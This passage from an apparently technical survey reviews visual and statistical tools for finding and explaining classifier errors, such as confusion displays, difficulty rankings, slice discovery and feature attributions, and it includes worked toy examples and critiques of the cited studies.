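Histograms merge cases into bars, but *Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2016) keeps one box per case, as in ModelTracker, and arranges the boxes for many classes. Each class has its own column and colour, and a box's vertical position shows its score. Solid boxes are cases the classifier correctly assigned to the class, striped boxes are cases it wrongly assigned there, and outlined boxes are cases of the class that it assigned elsewhere. In the column for the digit 5, image C would be a solid box at 0.80, image D would be a striped box at 0.50, and A and B would be outlined.

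Two classifiers with the same accuracy can look very different in this display. If a classifier's errors lie low in the columns and its correct predictions high, staff can check the low-scoring cases by hand and accept the rest. This check would catch few of the errors if they were mixed with correct predictions at every height.

In a controlled study by Ren and colleagues, practitioners assessed performance significantly faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. Squares would presumably help most with finding confident errors, because it shows scores by height and a confusion matrix doesn't show them. As with ModelTracker, the study doesn't establish that reading a classifier's results better leads people to build a better classifier.

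People who don't build classifiers have more basic difficulties. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2018) interviewed 18 people with different levels of expertise while they used ROC curves, confusion matrices or a simplified bar chart called Classee. Twelve had trouble with terms such as "false positive", and ten with the direction of errors. Five of the six who used a confusion matrix mixed up false positives and false negatives, partly because the rows and columns had identical class names. Labels such as "actual class A" and "classified as B" would be clearer.

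Like the wheel, Classee draws each error twice, once for the true class and once for the predicted class. Users found this odd at first but rarely gave wrong answers once used to it. The researchers had designed Classee themselves, and only two people at each level of expertise tried each display. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people misread these displays than of how often they do.

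### From ten classes to a thousand

Displays that work for ten digits soon run out of room as the number of classes grows. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues warn that using a separate colour for each class, as Squares does, can make a display illegible with more than about seven classes. The wheel has room for about 20 classes, and Classilist fits about 30 bar charts on one screen. A confusion matrix needs no class colours, but *ConfusionFlow* (2019) points out that doubling the number of classes cuts each cell's area to a quarter.

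A good model makes the errors in a matrix even harder to see. If colour represents the number of cases, the diagonal takes up most of the colour range and the errors look faint. In *NEO*, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022) remove the diagonal from the colour scale, or divide each row by its total so that small classes become as visible as large ones. They tried this on a model that recognises 13 kinds of element in screenshots of mobile apps. Text and icons made up most of the data and dominated the original matrix. After the change, they could see that the model often confused ticked checkboxes with icons.

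Görtler and colleagues had first surveyed 20 machine learning practitioners at Apple, nine of whom worked with hierarchical labels, such as lemon and orange within citrus and citrus within fruit. Neo lets users collapse a branch of the hierarchy into a single class by adding up its rows and columns. A lemon that the model labelled orange then counts as correct, because both are citrus, so a collapsed matrix never shows more errors than the full one. *ConfusionFlow* gives an example in which one model seemed better at separating broad groups only because it heavily confused classes within a group.

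Collapsing classes into groups can be worth it for the gain in readability. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a full matrix has 999,000 cells for errors. With 50,000 validation images, about 95% of those cells must be empty however bad the model is. Görtler and colleagues began with the whole hierarchy collapsed and opened one branch at a time. Among the geological formations, most classes had an accuracy of 91% to 99%, but the shore branch had only 88%. The model confused its two classes, lakeside and seaside, with each other. It also confused them with sandbars and promontories, which belong to a different branch, so anyone who opened only the shore branch would have missed those errors.

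Neo also handles cases with several labels, such as a comment that is both obscene and threatening. Eleven of the 20 practitioners worked with such cases. Neo doesn't let users open a cell to see the individual cases in it, although practitioners asked for this. More than about 100 classes are still hard to display if they have no hierarchy.

One way to organise such classes is to derive the groups from the errors. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, draw each class as a point and each kind of confusion as an arrow. An algorithm then looks for groups of classes that maximise the modularity,

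Q = (1/t) Σ (C_ij − out_i × in_j / t),

where the sum runs over pairs of classes in the same group. C_ij is the share of class i that the model labels as class j, out_i is the total of such errors leaving class i, in_j is the total arriving at class j, and t is the total of all errors. The subtracted term is the confusion one would expect if errors fell at random given those totals. A high Q therefore means that the model confuses classes within groups more than chance would produce.

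They applied this to CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, using simple classifiers trained to reproduce a neural network's predictions from its internal layers. The resulting groups differed from the dataset's 20 broader categories. For example, those categories divide mammals by size, while the groups based on errors put many animals together.

The arrows also revealed problems in the data. In an early layer, the network often classified flatfish as men but not men as flatfish, and many of the flatfish photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. The network also confused maples with oaks. The maples in the data often had red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks were mostly green. Recolouring five images of each changed the scores in the expected direction, which supports the idea that the network relied on leaf colour, though ten images are a small test.

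Other confusions came from the labels. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label images from the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby. People made fewer errors than the network, but like the network they confused boys, girls and babies with one another. A toddler can reasonably belong to two of these classes. If a model splits its score between "boy" and "baby" for such an image, the true label gets a low score and the case counts as poorly predicted, mostly because only one label is allowed.

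It is less clear what to do about such cases. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* recommends checking the labels when several models make the same mistake, and removing samples with mixed features if the class is large enough. Checking the labels is sensible, but removing samples is riskier because mixed pages will still turn up in use. If they are also missing from the held-out data, the measured accuracy will be too high.

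### Several models on the same cases

Developers often have to choose between models with similar accuracy. If two models each get 90 of 100 cases right, they may fail on the same ten cases or on twenty different ones, and one model can help correct the other only in the second situation. The wheel can compare two models by colouring each bar according to whether the other model would do better or worse on that bar's cases.

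To compare more models, Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025) propose sorting cases by which models agree on them, in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*. This requires at least two models, the same cases for all of them, a common output format and a rule for what counts as agreement. Classifiers agree when they predict the same class. A bar chart shows the number of cases for each combination of models, and clicking a bar shows its cases.

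Panavas and colleagues compared five models that classify dogs by breed. Two of them, VGG11 and EfficientNet, had the same average precision and a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, which is the number of predictions they share divided by the number of distinct predictions they make in total. If each model labels every image once, the two gave the same label to about 90% of the images. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that they rarely make the same predictions. The bar for cases on which those two agreed and the other three did not was very short, but it leaves out all the cases on which other models agreed too. The roughly 10% of images on which the two models differed are the ones worth inspecting before choosing between them.

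The team also built a tool for object detection, in which models both locate and classify objects, and compared it with FiftyOne, an established tool without set displays. Eight graduate students had five minutes for each of five tasks. They completed 35 of 40 tasks with the set display and 26 of 40 with FiftyOne. All eight could describe a pattern in a model's false detections with the set display, but only four could with FiftyOne. Only three students found the two most similar models with the set display, and none did with FiftyOne.

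The sample was very small, as Panavas and colleagues acknowledge, and the students worked with only six images. Most relied on a filter for selecting combinations of models and used the bar chart itself much less. The advantage may therefore come mainly from matching the models' predictions in advance, which a simple search form could also offer. Several students preferred FiftyOne for exploring a single model.

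## Ranking and grouping poorly predicted cases

If a classifier is wrong about a fifth of the 4,784 held-out patients in the admission data, a developer has more than 950 errors to examine. A display with one box per patient shows where the errors are, but the developer still has to choose which boxes to open. To help with this choice, some tools rank cases by difficulty, and others group similar cases and measure how well the model does on each group.

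Ideally, a ranking would also separate poor predictions by cause, because different causes need different fixes. A mislabeled case needs its label corrected. An ambiguous case fits more than one class, so even a very good model would be unsure about it. A rare case is labeled correctly but has few similar cases in the training data, so collecting more might help.

### Loss and margin

The simplest ranking sorts cases by log loss, which puts patients 10 and 2 at the top among the ten emergency patients. Mislabeled cases often rank near the top, but so do rare cases that the model misjudges and patients whose outcome was unlikely.

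The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. Computing it doesn't require a true label, so it also works for new cases. For the four digit images in the previous section, the margin is 0.02 for A, 0.10 for D, 0.70 for C and 0.84 for B. Sorting from smallest to largest margin puts A and D first. The classifier gave two digits similar scores for each of these images, as one would expect if the images are ambiguous. But B comes last, even though it is the worst error of the four.

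When true labels are available, a developer can subtract the highest other score from the true label's score. B then gets −0.89, D −0.10, A −0.02 and C 0.70. Ambiguous images are near zero and confident errors are at the negative end, where wrong labels and rare cases are still mixed together. Both measures depend on calibration, so the margin is of little use with a classifier that gives nearly every image a score close to 1.

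### The labels of nearest neighbours

A case can also be difficult because of where it lies in the data, whatever the classifier does with it. Chatzimparmpas, Paulovich and Kerren (2022), in *HardVis*, sort training cases into four types by the labels of their nearest neighbours. By default, the tool finds the five cases with the most similar features and counts how many have the same label as the case itself:

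- four or five: safe
- two or three: borderline
- one: rare
- none: outlier

Borderline cases are often ambiguous. An outlier may be mislabelled, or it may be an unusual patient with a correct label. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues warn against deleting these cases as noise without close analysis, because outliers can make up a large part of a small class.

Class sizes alone can cause many patients to be marked as rare or outliers. Suppose the features had no connection with admission. With 27% of patients admitted, an admitted patient would have no admitted patient among the five neighbours 21% of the time (0.73⁵) and exactly one 38% of the time. The rule would therefore mark 59% of admitted patients as rare or outliers, compared with 2% of those sent home, even if every label were correct.

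The mix of types can also change considerably with the number of neighbours, and HardVis lets users compare settings from 5 to 13. In a dataset of vehicle outlines, 47% of the training cases were safe and 35% borderline with 13 neighbours, but the researchers describe the mix with fewer neighbours as significantly different.

A hypothetical example of the tool's use involves a hospital analyst with records of 458 benign and 241 malignant breast tumours. An automatic cleaning method marks certain training cases for deletion. The analyst examines seven benign tumours that lie among the malignant ones, asks the doctors to check the labels and deletes the cases. Another seven cases lie between the two classes, and the analyst keeps them because their features vary in ways that could help the model.

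Errors on the test data fell from ten to six. The model no longer missed any malignant tumours, but it still misclassified six benign ones. This is weak evidence for the method, because HardVis displays test performance after every step, so a user can keep whichever steps happen to improve results on those test cases. The analyst also deleted the seven tumours without waiting for the doctors' answer. If the labels were correct, the deletion removed the cases from which the model could have learned that such tumours may be benign.

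Five machine learning experts saw a demonstration of HardVis, and all of them preferred it to fully automatic cleaning. Two doubted it would work well with hundreds of features or more than three classes.

### Behaviour during training

A neural network usually goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit (2020), in *InstanceFlow*, record the predicted class of every case after each epoch and calculate three measures. For case i with true label C(i) and prediction P(i, j) in epoch j, out of k epochs and n classes, they are

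- misclassification score: S(i) = (1/k) Σ [P(i, j) ≠ C(i)], the share of epochs with a wrong prediction
- variability: V(i) = (number of different classes predicted for i) / n
- frequency: F(i) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ [P(i, j) ≠ P(i, j + 1)], the share of steps between epochs at which the prediction changed.

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The following example uses ten classes, ten epochs and three invented images, all labelled "car".

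| Image | Predictions | S | V | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, bulky car | car 3 times, then truck 7 times | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Vehicle that could be either | car and truck in turn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Truck with a wrong label | truck 8 times, then car twice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

The ambiguous vehicle stands out for its high frequency. The old car and the mislabelled truck have almost the same values and differ only in the order of their predictions. The network stopped classifying the old car correctly as training went on, whereas it memorised the truck's wrong label near the end. The truck would look correctly classified in a plot of the final predictions, but the training history can reveal that its label is wrong.

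InstanceFlow shows these histories as bands that flow between classes from one epoch to the next, next to a table that users can sort by each measure. In the researchers' example, a simple network learns to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and confuses cars with trucks. Sorting by high misclassification score and low variability brings up old, bulky cars that the network classified correctly in early epochs but later labeled "truck". For many modern cars, the label changed from "truck" to "car".

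Pühringer and colleagues suggest that the network relied on features of modern cars, and that more images of old ones might help. They did not retrain the network to test this. Looking only at the top of a sorted list also doesn't show how many old cars the network classified correctly. The display becomes cluttered when more than about 100 cases are selected, and datasets with 15 or more classes are hard to explore.

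### The layer at which a prediction settles

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) uses these lists to measure how early the network settles on a class. At each layer, its tool, DifficultyEyes, finds the most similar training images and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's final prediction. If the votes of five layers are plane, ship, plane, ship and ship, and the network predicts "ship", the prediction depth is four.

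Prediction depth is calculated without the image's own true label, so a wrong prediction can also settle early. DifficultyEyes therefore combines it with the share of an image's nearest neighbours, compared pixel by pixel, that have a different label, and with how often people disagree with the recorded label. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 each had 51 human labels.

The table shows how a typical held-out case of each kind would look on all these measures.

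| Measure | Wrong label | Ambiguous case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | high | moderate | low to high |
| Margin | large | small | small to large |
| Neighbours with the same label | few or none | some | few or none |
| Predictions during training | steadily against the label | changing | often wrong |
| Prediction depth | early | late | often late |
| Human labels | agree on another class | disagree | agree with the label |

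Only the human labels separate all three kinds. Prediction depth should help to tell wrong labels from rare cases, but there are exceptions. Meng and colleagues found a truck without a cab that the network classified as a ship from a very early layer, though people recognised it easily. For some planes that people also found easy, the network settled on the wrong class only in a late layer, apparently because it confused their vapour trails with parts of a bird.

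Correct predictions can also be suspicious. The network classified some images correctly and early even though people found them unclear, and the training data contained nearly identical images. Ranking by loss would put the unclear images at the bottom of the list. The explanations are still guesses. The researchers say that further tests are needed, and they have not yet evaluated the tool with users.

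### When experts disagree about the label

Most datasets have only one label per case, so developers can't check whether experts would agree on it. *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance* (Görge, Haedecke and Mock, 2023) examines a neural network that detects bleeding inside the skull, using 490 head CT scans with several labels each. Three senior radiologists had each labelled every scan. The researchers also had a second set of labels, which combined the judgements of three more radiologists, and treated these labels as if they came from a fourth.

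The network's accuracy was 92.4% when measured against the fourth radiologist's labels and 88% against the third's. Its predictions were the same both times, and the difference came mainly from scans on which the radiologists disagreed.

| Radiologists who reported bleeding | Scans | Network also reported bleeding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 68% |
| Two | 28 | 11 | 39% |
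| One | 25 | 3 | 12% |

(The shares here follow from the counts. Görge and colleagues print 61% and 44% in the last two rows, which don't match their own counts.)

The network missed bleeding in 57 of these 251 scans, and 51 of the misses were among the 90 disputed scans. Whether the misses count as errors depends on how the developer combines the labels. By majority vote, a scan on which only one radiologist saw bleeding counts as healthy, so 22 of the 57 misses become correct predictions. The counts don't show who was right. A single radiologist may have spotted bleeding that the others overlooked or mistaken a flaw in the image for bleeding.

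Radiologists also disagreed about the type of bleeding. Of 13 scans labelled as epidural bleeding, the network recognised one as epidural but reported subdural bleeding, which occurs very close by, in 11. The researchers conclude that it had not learned to tell the two apart, possibly because the training data contained few epidural cases. But six of the 13 scans apparently had both labels, so reporting subdural bleeding in them was correct. In four of the seven scans without a subdural label, at least one radiologist had seen subdural bleeding.

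A developer without several expert opinions can look for wrong labels by starting from a few labels they are sure of. *d-DQIVAR* (Hong, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) lists DataDebugger among the tools that do this. Users of DataDebugger select trusted items, and the software uses them to find and correct mislabelled ones. This works best when similar cases belong to the same class, which is least certain for rare and ambiguous cases.

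### Events that go with errors

A ranked list can reveal a pattern if the cases at the top have something in common. Grouping tools search for such patterns directly. Gotz and Sun (2014), in *Visualizing Accuracy to Improve Predictive Model Performance*, did this for a model that predicts heart valve replacement from patients' medical histories. For each type of event t, such as a laboratory test or a medication, they calculate

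p(t) = correctly predicted patients with event t / all correctly predicted patients

n(t) = wrongly predicted patients with event t / all wrongly predicted patients.

Each event is a circle in a scatterplot, with p on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical. An event on the diagonal is equally common in both groups. Events above the diagonal are more common among the wrongly predicted patients, and events below it among the correctly predicted ones. In one example, about 50% of the correctly predicted patients had a potassium medication in their records, compared with about 20% of the wrongly predicted ones.

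To convert these figures into error rates, a developer also needs to know how often the model is wrong overall. If it is wrong for 20% of 1,000 patients, it makes 200 wrong predictions and 800 correct ones.

| Patients | Correct | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With potassium | 400 | 40 | 440 | 9% |
| Without potassium | 400 | 160 | 560 | 29% |

In general, if e is the overall error rate, the error rate among patients with the event is

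e × n / (e × n + (1 − e) × p).

If the overall error rate were 5%, the same circle would mean error rates of about 2% with potassium and 8% without it. The circle's appearance depends on a correlation measure and the odds ratio, which doesn't depend on the overall error rate. The odds of an error are 40/400 with potassium and 160/400 without it, so the ratio is 0.25 in both examples.

The user can pick an event from the scatterplot to split the patients into groups on a timeline coloured by average accuracy. They can then train a separate model on a poorly predicted group. Gotz and Sun present this as preliminary work and don't report whether the separate models were more accurate. A model for a small group also has fewer patients to learn from.

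An event may be associated with errors without causing them. Suppose that valve replacement is rare and the model predicts it for nobody. Every wrongly predicted patient then had the operation, so any test that doctors routinely order before surgery will lie above the diagonal. Adding more information about that test won't necessarily improve the predictions. Separate scatterplots for missed operations and false alarms would make this pattern easier to recognise. Krause and colleagues, whose admission model a later section covers, instead group patients by the explanations of the model's predictions.

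### Finding slices automatically

Photographs don't come with a list of events, so tools for images have to find slices (groups of cases that share a describable property) before they can measure how well the model does on them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) distinguishes tools that group similar errors and then describe each group from tools that describe every image and then group images by their descriptions.

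*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the first approach to models that detect objects in photographs. Such a model can mark a car where there is none (a false positive) or miss a car (a false negative). VISLIX crops each error from the photograph with its surroundings and converts the cropped image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. An algorithm then looks for dense clusters of errors and leaves out isolated ones.

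A language model that can read images answers fixed questions about each error, such as what the weather is or whether anything blocks the view. A second language model generates up to ten follow-up questions, writes an explanation of the error and then summarises the explanations for the whole cluster. Users can edit the summary, select a region of the plot to create a new slice or use words to search for errors.

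VISLIX found 13 slices for a car detector, including errors at airports and with motorcycles. Six experts in driver assistance each tried the tool for half an hour, three with the car and person detectors and three with the dog and chair detectors. One noticed a dense cluster of people with horses that the algorithm had not reported as a slice. The same expert found labelling mistakes in the airport slice, where the detector had found a car that the labeller had not marked.

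The researchers then retrained the person detector for one more epoch on images resembling eight of the slices. Its mean average precision, a common measure of detection performance, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788. An extra epoch on the original data lowered it to 0.727, so the gain did not come from longer training alone. But the researchers appear to have measured the gain on the same validation images that the slices came from, so a fresh set of images would give a fairer estimate.

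HiBug2 describes images before grouping them. A language model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images. HiBug2 then gives every image a tag for each attribute, such as "white" for the colour of a bear. Images that share any given combination of tags form a slice, for example white teddy bears that are not holding anything.

With 20 attributes and four tags for each, there are 72,960 combinations of three tags and more than 1.2 million combinations of four. HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag can never make a group of images larger, so the search can drop any group with fewer than ten images, along with every combination that adds tags to it. This made the search about 510 times as fast as checking every combination of four.

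HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if performance is at least 0.2 below the model's average. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for one classifier and 384 for another. For four models that estimate people's poses, it found between 2,053 and 11,357. These are too many descriptions to read one by one, so the tool ranks the slices by performance and uses the worst ones to choose new training images.

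Chen and colleagues tested these choices on separate data. Adding 500 images chosen by HiBug2 raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 0.780 to 0.839, while adding 500 random images raised it to 0.817. More than half the gain therefore came from having more data, and using the slices to choose images added 2.2 percentage points. For object detection, random images hardly helped, while images chosen by HiBug2 raised mean average precision from 0.651 to 0.683.

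*VibE* leaves more of the work to the user. It clusters all the images, not only the errors, by their embeddings. A language model captions each image, and GPT-4 summarises each cluster's captions. GPT-4 also compares the captions of the ten worst and ten best images in a cluster and suggests ten concepts that might explain the difference. The user can then search the whole dataset for a concept and compare the resulting group with other groups.

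In one case study, an engineer used VibE to examine the cluster of images on which an object detector did worst. Most of the images showed fruit at markets, and the labels sometimes marked single bananas and sometimes a whole bunch. A search for "fruit in market" returned 77 of the cluster's 109 images. On the remaining images, the detector no longer did significantly worse than on the dataset as a whole. The problem was therefore largely inconsistent labeling, which changing the model would not have fixed.

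Seven engineers were interviewed before VibE's case studies, and six took part in them, two for each task. They explored their models for 15 to 20 minutes. As with VISLIX, the studies show that experts can use the tool to find plausible problems, but not how often they would miss a problem or believe in one that isn't there. HiBug2's tests compared models rather than users, so they give little evidence of whether people understand its slices.

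### Small groups and many comparisons

A group can look bad by chance, especially if it is small. One expert who tried VISLIX searched for cars in snow and got a slice with five false positives and eight false negatives. Its recall was 0.27, compared with 0.78 for the car detector overall. That recall implies the detector found only three of the 11 cars, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.61.

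The slice also looks worse because of how it was formed. The search returned only errors, and VISLIX added correct detections only if their embeddings were close enough to that of an error. It would leave out a car that the detector found in a different kind of snowy scene. To measure how well the detector works in snow, someone would have to collect all the snowy images first and then count the errors.

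Testing many groups makes chance findings almost certain. If a developer tests 400 events at the 5% level and none of them is related to errors, about 20 will appear significant. HiBug2's rule has the same problem. For a classifier with an accuracy of 0.78, a group of ten images counts as an error slice if at most five predictions are correct. That happens by chance in about 5% of such groups, so 10,000 groups of ten would produce nearly 500 error slices even if the model had no particular weakness.

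Chen and colleagues report that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, and they attribute this to difficulties in the task itself. Random differences between the models probably don't explain the overlap. But all four models were run on the same images, so a few hard photographs could make the same slices rank worst for every model, whether or not the tags describe what made those photographs hard.

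*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ranks slices by how similar their errors are, with a penalty for small slices. It multiplies the similarity score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the size of the slice and τ is a setting. With τ = 20, a slice of five cases keeps 22% of its score and a slice of 50 keeps 92%. The penalty keeps tiny slices from filling the top of the list, but it doesn't account for the number of slices searched.

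One way to do so is to estimate how many findings chance would produce. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply this idea to errors of language models with a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and calculates the difference in error rate between cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no values among the cases to create decoys, which have no real connection with the errors. If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

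(L/K) × (decoys above the threshold) / (real properties above the threshold).

Suppose a developer has 400 events and 1,000 decoys. If 30 events and 20 decoys show a difference of at least 15 percentage points, chance alone would explain about 8 of the 30 events, or 27%. At a threshold of 25 points, perhaps ten events and two decoys remain, and the estimate falls to 8%. JANUS accepts estimates of up to 10%. It then checks the selected properties on cases not used in the selection, where the difference must be in the same direction and still be at least ten points.

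Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions that required a language model to look up codes in linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which reflected this difficulty with long chains. It confirmed none on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public tests.

Finding no difference in samples this small is weak evidence that none exists. In simulations with similar numbers of cases, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points in less than 10% of runs. It confirmed a difference in about 80% of runs only when that difference was at least 36 points. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for multiple tests, selected the same properties as JANUS in the real data and raised fewer false alarms when there were no real differences. Developers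 therefore don't need decoys for this purpose, but they need enough cases and a separate set for checking.

VibE shows 95% confidence intervals for the groups it compares, which are useful for a single comparison. But the intervals don't account for a user having picked the worst of 50 clusters, and they treat every image as separate evidence. In a study of a model that reconstructs faces, the worst cluster consisted mostly of photographs of the same woman in headscarves. Photographs of one woman can't show how the model does on headscarves in general, however many there are. The engineer sensibly searched the other faces for headscarves and hats, and the model did worse on those too.

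### Descriptions that don't fit

A group of cases can have a high error rate but the wrong description. VISLIX attributed one group of a dog detector's errors to towels and pillows that the detector had mistaken for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of the dog or that something was covering the dog. Most explanations of the individual errors were sound, but the language model introduced the mistake when it summarised them. For a group of very small chairs, the summary attributed the errors to fabrics and reflective surfaces, not to the chairs' size. The researchers added the relative size of each detection to the instructions, but the language model often did not use it.

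Other descriptions, such as VibE's summary "people in various clothing", are so vague that they could apply to almost any group. VibE's search also handles negation and numbers poorly, so a search for people not wearing hats may return people with hats. A user who then compares error rates is measuring a different group from the one they searched for.

VibE ranks its suggested concepts by AUC, which measures how well each concept separates the ten worst-predicted images from the ten best. A concept unrelated to the errors would score 0.5 on average, but the best of ten such concepts would reach about 0.7 by chance. GPT-4 derives the concepts from the captions of those same 20 images, which also favours high scores. Searching for a concept elsewhere in the data is therefore a much better test than the ranking.

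Konforti and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem, because the language model that describes a slice has no access to how the classifier works. It can describe what the images have in common but not what caused the errors. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Changing a concept and recalculating the prediction shows whether the prediction depends on it. The description is therefore based on the classifier's computation, but the method only works for models built in this way, and someone has to supply or generate the concepts.

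The usual benchmark score doesn't assess descriptions either. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers mostly report Precision@k, the share of the top k cases in a discovered slice that belong to a known problem group, so a tool can get a perfect score with a misleading description. They tend to avoid recall because a tool may split one known group into several or merge two, which makes the result depend on how they match slices to groups. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether particular cases belong to a slice, which helps define the group but doesn't explain why the model fails on it.

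A stronger test is to write down the description, collect new cases that match it and see whether the model does badly on those too. Chen and colleagues did something similar by having GPT propose difficult combinations of tags without giving it any information about the models. Average performance on the proposed combinations was 18% below the overall level for both image classification and object detection, and 27% below for pose estimation.

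## Explaining one prediction, and when the explanation is wrong

Instance-level explanations are meant to show what led a classifier to its prediction for one patient, which its poor performance on a group doesn't reveal. Some methods remove features from a case until the prediction changes, others give each feature a number for its contribution, and others let a person edit the case and watch the score. These methods describe different things about a prediction, so two of them can give different explanations for the same patient and both be right. An explanation has low fidelity, and is wrong, when it misdescribes what the model computes.

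A small model makes the differences easy to check. It predicts hospital admission from three drugs, and each feature is 1 if the patient received the drug and 0 otherwise:

log-odds of admission = −1 + 2 × antibiotic + 0.8 × diuretic + 0.5 × saline.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, so positive log-odds mean a prediction of admission. The patient received all three drugs. The table shows the model's output for this record and for every version of it with one or more drugs deleted.

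| Drugs in the record | Log-odds | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotic, diuretic, saline | 2.3 | 0.909 | admitted |
| antibiotic, diuretic | 1.8 | 0.858 | admitted |
| antibiotic, saline | 1.5 | 0.818 | admitted |
| diuretic, saline | 0.3 | 0.574 | admitted |
| antibiotic | 1.0 | 0.731 | admitted |
| diuretic | −0.2 | 0.450 | sent home |
| saline | −0.5 | 0.378 | sent home |
| none | −1.0 | 0.269 | sent home |

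### Removing features until the prediction changes

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, wanted to show advertisers why a classifier had marked a web page as objectionable. Their explanation is a set of words from the page. Deleting all of these words changes the predicted class, but deleting only some of them does not.

The search starts by deleting each word on its own. If no single deletion changes the class, the algorithm takes the word that moved the score furthest towards the other class and tries deleting each remaining word along with it. It keeps extending the most promising set, for up to 30 rounds by default, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. A final check drops words that didn't need to be deleted.

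For the toy patient, deleting the antibiotic lowers the log-odds from 2.3 to 0.3, a larger drop than for either of the other drugs, but the model still predicts admission. Deleting the diuretic as well lowers the log-odds to −0.5, and the prediction changes. Putting either drug back restores the prediction of admission, so both deletions are necessary, and the explanation consists of the antibiotic and the diuretic.

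Removing the antibiotic and the saline also changes the prediction, since the log-odds become −0.2, so this pair is a second explanation. The original algorithm would list both pairs. A tool that stops at the first will show only the antibiotic and the diuretic, and a doctor may conclude that the saline played no part.

For linear models such as this one, Martens and Provost prove that no explanation is shorter than the first one found. The search deletes words in order of their contribution. If the two largest contributions together are too small to change the class, no other two words can change it either, and the same holds for any number of words. This guarantee does not extend to models in which features interact. In practice, a further search that took up to two hours per explanation shortened fewer than 1% of them, and only by one word.

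Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of which had adult content, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. The explanations typically contained about a dozen words. They also tried to summarise the whole classifier as a decision tree, but even a tree with 327 nodes matched only 87% of the classifier's predictions.

Medication records, like web pages, each contain only a few of the possible features. Krause and colleagues therefore adopted the method for their hospital admission model, but they changed the algorithm because they needed an explanation for every patient. Their version does not limit the length of an explanation. Sometimes no single deletion changes the score. This can happen when the model treats two drugs as interchangeable, because deleting one has no effect while the other remains. The algorithm then deletes a drug at random and continues, and at the end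 it removes unnecessary drugs from the explanation. If the prediction never changes, the explanation is the patient's whole record.

That last rule limits what the method can show about missed admissions. In the toy model every drug raises the score, so no deletion can change a prediction from "sent home" to "admitted", and the explanation is everything the patient received. Martens and Provost deliberately left such cases out. They consider explaining why a case did not reach the class of interest a different task, since the answer is often just that the evidence was missing.

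### Giving each feature a number

Attributions cover all the features at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model around one case with a simple linear model. It creates altered copies of the case, records the score of each copy and fits a linear model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

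Here f(z) is the original model's score for copy z, the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original case, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

If the eight records in the table are used as the copies, with equal weights and no penalty, the coefficients are 0.41 for the antibiotic, 0.15 for the diuretic and 0.09 for saline. If nearly all the weight goes to records with at most one deletion, they shrink to 0.33, 0.09 and 0.05. Both calculations use the same patient and model, and differ only in the definition of "close".

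SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. The idea is to start from a baseline, add the patient's features one at a time and note how much each one changes the output. Since the result can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

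The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include feature i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and the others have baseline values. The factorials give the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the toy model, the antibiotic adds 2 to the log-odds whichever drugs are already in the record. With an empty record as the baseline, the Shapley values are therefore 2, 0.8 and 0.5. They add up to 3.3, the difference between the patient's log-odds (2.3) and the baseline's (−1). The Shapley values for the scores, rather than the log-odds, are 0.41, 0.14 and 0.09.

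An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features. With the 398 medications in the admission data, that could mean more than 10¹¹⁹ subsets, so software takes samples or uses the model's structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists many variants. For example, KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to sampled subsets, while TreeSHAP calculates exact values for models made of decision trees. Two results labelled "SHAP" may therefore come from different calculations.

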